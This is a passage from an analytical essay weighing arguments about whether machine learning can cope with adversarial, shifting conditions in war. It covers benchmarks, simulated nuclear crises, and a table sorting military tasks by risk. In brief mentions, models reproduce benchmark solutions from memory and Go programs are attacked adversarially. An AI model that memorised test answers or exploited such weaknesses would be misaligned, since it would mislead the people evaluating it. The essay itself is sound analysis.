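A general's work is less narrow, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain, unlike a machine, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. Some critics reply that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could measure the initial state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles. That is a good objection to copying a particular brain, but learning systems do not work that way, and KataGo's developers did not simulate a Go master. If a brain can respond well without a complete model of its surroundings, it is unclear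 why a machine should need one.

The argument is stronger when it turns to the universal approximation theorem, which proves that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The theorem concerns a fixed function and does not guarantee that training on limited data will find the right network, so it does not support the conclusion some people draw from it, that networks can learn anything. If the enemy keeps changing which vehicles carry rockets, there is no fixed function from pictures to labels for the network to approximate.

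### Games without instructions

Landgrebe and Smith also question the test scores cited as evidence of general ability. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a flawed test does not show that the ability is missing. But they expect machines to fail on tests that developers constantly renew, keep out of the training data and protect against optimisation, because they think machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. They think a 2025 study of reasoning models already makes this obvious.

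ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes fairly close to such a test. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The score with the standard harness is fairer for comparing models.

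OpenAI had six months to train its model on similar games, so the score probably overstates how well the model handles something entirely new. But such a rise in that time is still hard to reconcile with the prediction. The Astra models also found a route through the UK government's hardest cyber range that its designers had not known about, which is further evidence against the prediction.

But the games do not respond strategically to the player. An obstacle may move when the player does, but no one redesigns a game because a player has worked it out, and a player who fails can restart the level. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence of how models handle unfamiliar situations, but very weak evidence of how they handle opponents who adapt. In a closer imitation of war, a human designer would study recordings of the model's play after each round and change the rules to defeat it, and the model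 could not restart. People would presumably do worse on this test too, so they would have to take it for comparison.

### Confusion, pressure and the Data Rate Theorem

Military critics start from the conditions of war, but they disagree about how much machines can still do. In *Carl von Clausewitz, the Fog-of-War, and the AI Revolution*, Wallace (2018) draws his limits from control theory. He starts with the Data Rate Theorem, which states that an unstable system can be controlled only if information about it arrives faster than the system creates uncertainty.

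Suppose the uncertainty about an interceptor's position doubles every second, and each bit of information halves it. One bit a second is then just enough to keep the uncertainty constant. If jamming lets through only one bit every two seconds, the uncertainty doubles every two seconds and grows from one metre to about a kilometre in 20 seconds.

Wallace extends this kind of limit to armies, driverless traffic and autonomous weapons. He expects them to collapse suddenly under confusion and pressure instead of getting gradually worse. In his account, a collapsed targeting system treats everything as an enemy. The theorem is well established, but the extension relies on analogies with physics, including a kind of temperature for cognition, and real armies may not behave like that.

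Wallace (2022), in *How AI founders on adversarial landscapes of fog and friction*, concludes that no AI "or other cognitive systems" can be immune to failure against a sophisticated opponent. That includes a human headquarters, so his conclusion is not a reason to prefer people to machines. Wallace also builds a mathematical model of non-ergodic cognition, which Landgrebe and Smith would presumably regard as impossible except as a partial model.

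### Guessing the reason for a surprise

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue on logical grounds that command requires abduction, while machine learning relies on induction, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction.

Suppose a scout finds that a retreating enemy has left a bridge standing. Induction means reasoning from earlier cases. If the enemy left in a hurry in 18 of the last 20 retreats with an intact bridge, it probably left in a hurry this time. Abduction means reasoning to the best explanation for why this particular bridge is standing. The enemy may have been in a hurry, but it may instead plan to come back across the bridge, or have hidden guns on the far side. If it has never done either before, counting earlier cases won't reveal these possibilities.

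Hunter and Bowen apply this argument to tactical as well as strategic command. This makes them more pessimistic than most critics, some of whom think AI could be good at tactics but not at strategy.

The distinction is useful, but a program trained by induction may still perform abduction when it is used. A language model trained on millions of texts can list explanations for an intact bridge and suggest what the scout should check. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, 86% of the games included an accidental escalation, and the models reasoned about how the opponent would interpret it. In one case, a model's reasoning raised the concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose. In another, a model's reasoning treated the accident as an advantage because the opponent might now believe the model was unpredictable. These are guesses about hidden causes, which is what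 abduction produces. Such guesses can be wrong, and Payne's models did misjudge each other, but Hunter and Bowen claim that machine learning cannot supply this kind of reasoning at all.

They see undecidability as the biggest obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every instance of it. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can simulate a general-purpose computer, so no program can work out the winner from every possible position. But no human player can do that either, and people still finish their games.

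### Boyd's loop and the economics of prediction

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). Many armies hope AI will take them through the loop faster than the enemy. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects that this hope leaves out orientation, the step Boyd considered most important. Orientation is the picture of the world through which a commander interprets what he sees. It depends on culture, experience and the situation as it develops, and it also shapes what he notices.

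Johnson concludes that AI cannot reliably help people understand the strategic environment, let alone replace them. He thinks it can speed up some standardised work, such as logistics, satellite navigation and sorting open-source intelligence. But he doubts that armies can confine it to small decisions, because a tactical decision can have strategic effects, and people under stress tend to defer to machines.

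He admits that human intuition also produces biases and blind spots, and claims only that it gives people "a sporting chance". Orientation can itself cause a surprise, as it did for the Israeli officers whose experience of Hamas misled them before 7 October.

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) make a more moderate argument, based on economics. They treat machine learning as a way to make prediction cheaper. They argue that cheaper prediction makes data and judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. By judgement they mean deciding what outcomes are worth. A program can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

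They therefore expect AI to help most where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration. In intelligence and planning, data may be plentiful but judgement is difficult, so people and machines have to work together. Strategy and command have neither good data nor clear goals. Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a weapon with precise instructions may attack the wrong target. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), their longer article, concludes that relying on AI makes people more important in war.

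Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they can account for both success and failure. They also expect an enemy to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, which can move a task from one of their categories to another. For example, a forecast of drone attacks has plentiful data when thousands of flights have been recorded, but much of that record becomes misleading once the attackers begin to fly decoy missions.

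Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, compares war with eight conditions that favour machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include many examples, clear feedback, tolerance for error, and a relationship between inputs and outputs that does not change quickly. War does not meet most of these conditions, although armies do tolerate a fair amount of error. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, as its supporters expect, it will also undermine the stability that machine learning needs.

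In his view, automation works best where institutions make a task stable through standard forms, shared procedures and agreed rules. Ukraine's drones show that physical constraints can also make a task stable. A front line has few standard forms, but a tank there is still recognizable as a tank. Ukraine has also collected far more battlefield data than Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 description of war would suggest, though most of it concerns drones and vehicles, and very little concerns decisions such as when to ask for a ceasefire.

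### People learn from the past too

Nearly all of these critics compare machines with what good commanders can do. But people also learn from past wars, and they often learn the wrong lesson or take a long time to learn the right one. On the Western Front in the First World War, the generals were capable of abduction and orientation and had years of daily feedback. Both sides kept changing their weapons and tactics, but the front hardly moved until 1918.

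A fair test would give people and machines the same unfamiliar problem and the same information. Machines can do worse than people. Hunter and Bowen, citing Goldfarb and Lindsay, write that a simpler threat fooled the AI from DARPA's dogfight trials because it had adapted too closely to complex ones. A human pilot would probably not have that weakness but might have others.

There are also features of war that the enemy cannot change. A shell follows the laws of ballistics, and a 60-tonne tank cannot safely cross a bridge built for 20 tonnes. But these regularities do not always help the defender. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so a defender can predict both paths exactly and still not know which object to shoot at.

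The computer scientist David Parnas raised this problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to Lindsay, Parnas objected that the software would depend on assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. He added that military software usually becomes reliable only because people repair it in the field, and mentioned programmers who travelled by helicopter to Navy ships. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time for such repairs.

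His objection is strongest where a system has to work the first time. The argument from shifted data assumes that the model stays the same while the world changes, so it is weaker where there is time to repair the system. *Beyond the Board* reports, for example, that attacks on the retrained Go programs took more computing power to find than attacks on the undefended one. A language model can also change its approach during a task without retraining, as it must when it works out the rules of an unfamiliar game. That could shorten some repairs from weeks to minutes, provided the model gets feedback that the enemy has not falsified.

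### Sorting military tasks

Since the general argument fails, each task needs its own assessment of how far an opponent can alter the relevant data and whether the army can recover from an error. An army can average out errors if each one wastes a night's work, but not if a single error loses its only headquarters.

| Task | What an opponent can alter | What an error usually costs |
|---|---|---|
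| Maintenance | How hard the equipment has to work | A spare part or a day's delay |
| Navigation | Radio and satellite signals, but not the terrain | A drone, occasionally a crew |
| Target recognition | Appearance, heat and the number of decoys | A wasted missile, or the lives of people hit by mistake |
| Forecasting enemy action | Almost everything the forecast relies on | Anything from a wasted patrol to a lost front |
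| Command | The evidence and the aims of the war | Often something the army cannot replace |

Maintenance is the easiest case for machine learning. A program that predicts engine failures from vibration and flying hours will need new data if the army moves to a desert, and an enemy can force crews to fly more. But the enemy cannot easily change how a bearing wears out. Replacing a part too early wastes some money, but missing a crack can kill a crew, so mechanics should keep inspecting the parts whose failure would bring an aircraft down.

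An opponent can jam satellite navigation signals or send false ones. False signals do less harm to a system that also uses a camera and motion sensors, because it can detect when their readings conflict with the satellite data. The consequences of a navigation error depend on the vehicle. An army can accept losing a small drone, but a missile that strays into a neutral country may start another war.

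Target recognition shows that it is better to classify the uses of models than the models themselves. If 82% of the objects a program picks out are real launchers, a commander can reasonably use it to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone. But if the same program fires without review, nearly one shot in five hits something else, possibly a wooden decoy or a school bus.

When an army forecasts enemy action, its data come from the enemy's own behavior, which the enemy can change whenever that is most useful to it. Even without deception, an army's past failures may be a poor guide to the future if the enemy is slowly running out of strength, as Friedman argued. Such a forecast can still help to place a few gun crews, which can move again the next day, but it is a poor reason to strip a whole sector of its reserves, because an attack there may come before they can return.

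Command includes several of these tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review, distinguishes strategic, operational and tactical decisions by their scope, impact and time horizon. A program can do routine work at each level, such as checking whether there is enough fuel for a plan. But the enemy can falsify a headquarters' reports. It can also change what the war is about, for example by attacking civilians or offering a ceasefire, and no training data can determine what a government should want after that.

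It is also not always clear where the machine's part in a decision ends. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that AI-enabled command systems spread thinking across a network of people and machines, instead of just speeding up what a staff already does. A commander who decides to send in the last reserve may be relying on a forecast, a summary and a ranked list of options, all produced by programs. If all three contain the same mistake, the commander may not discover it until after sending the reserve.
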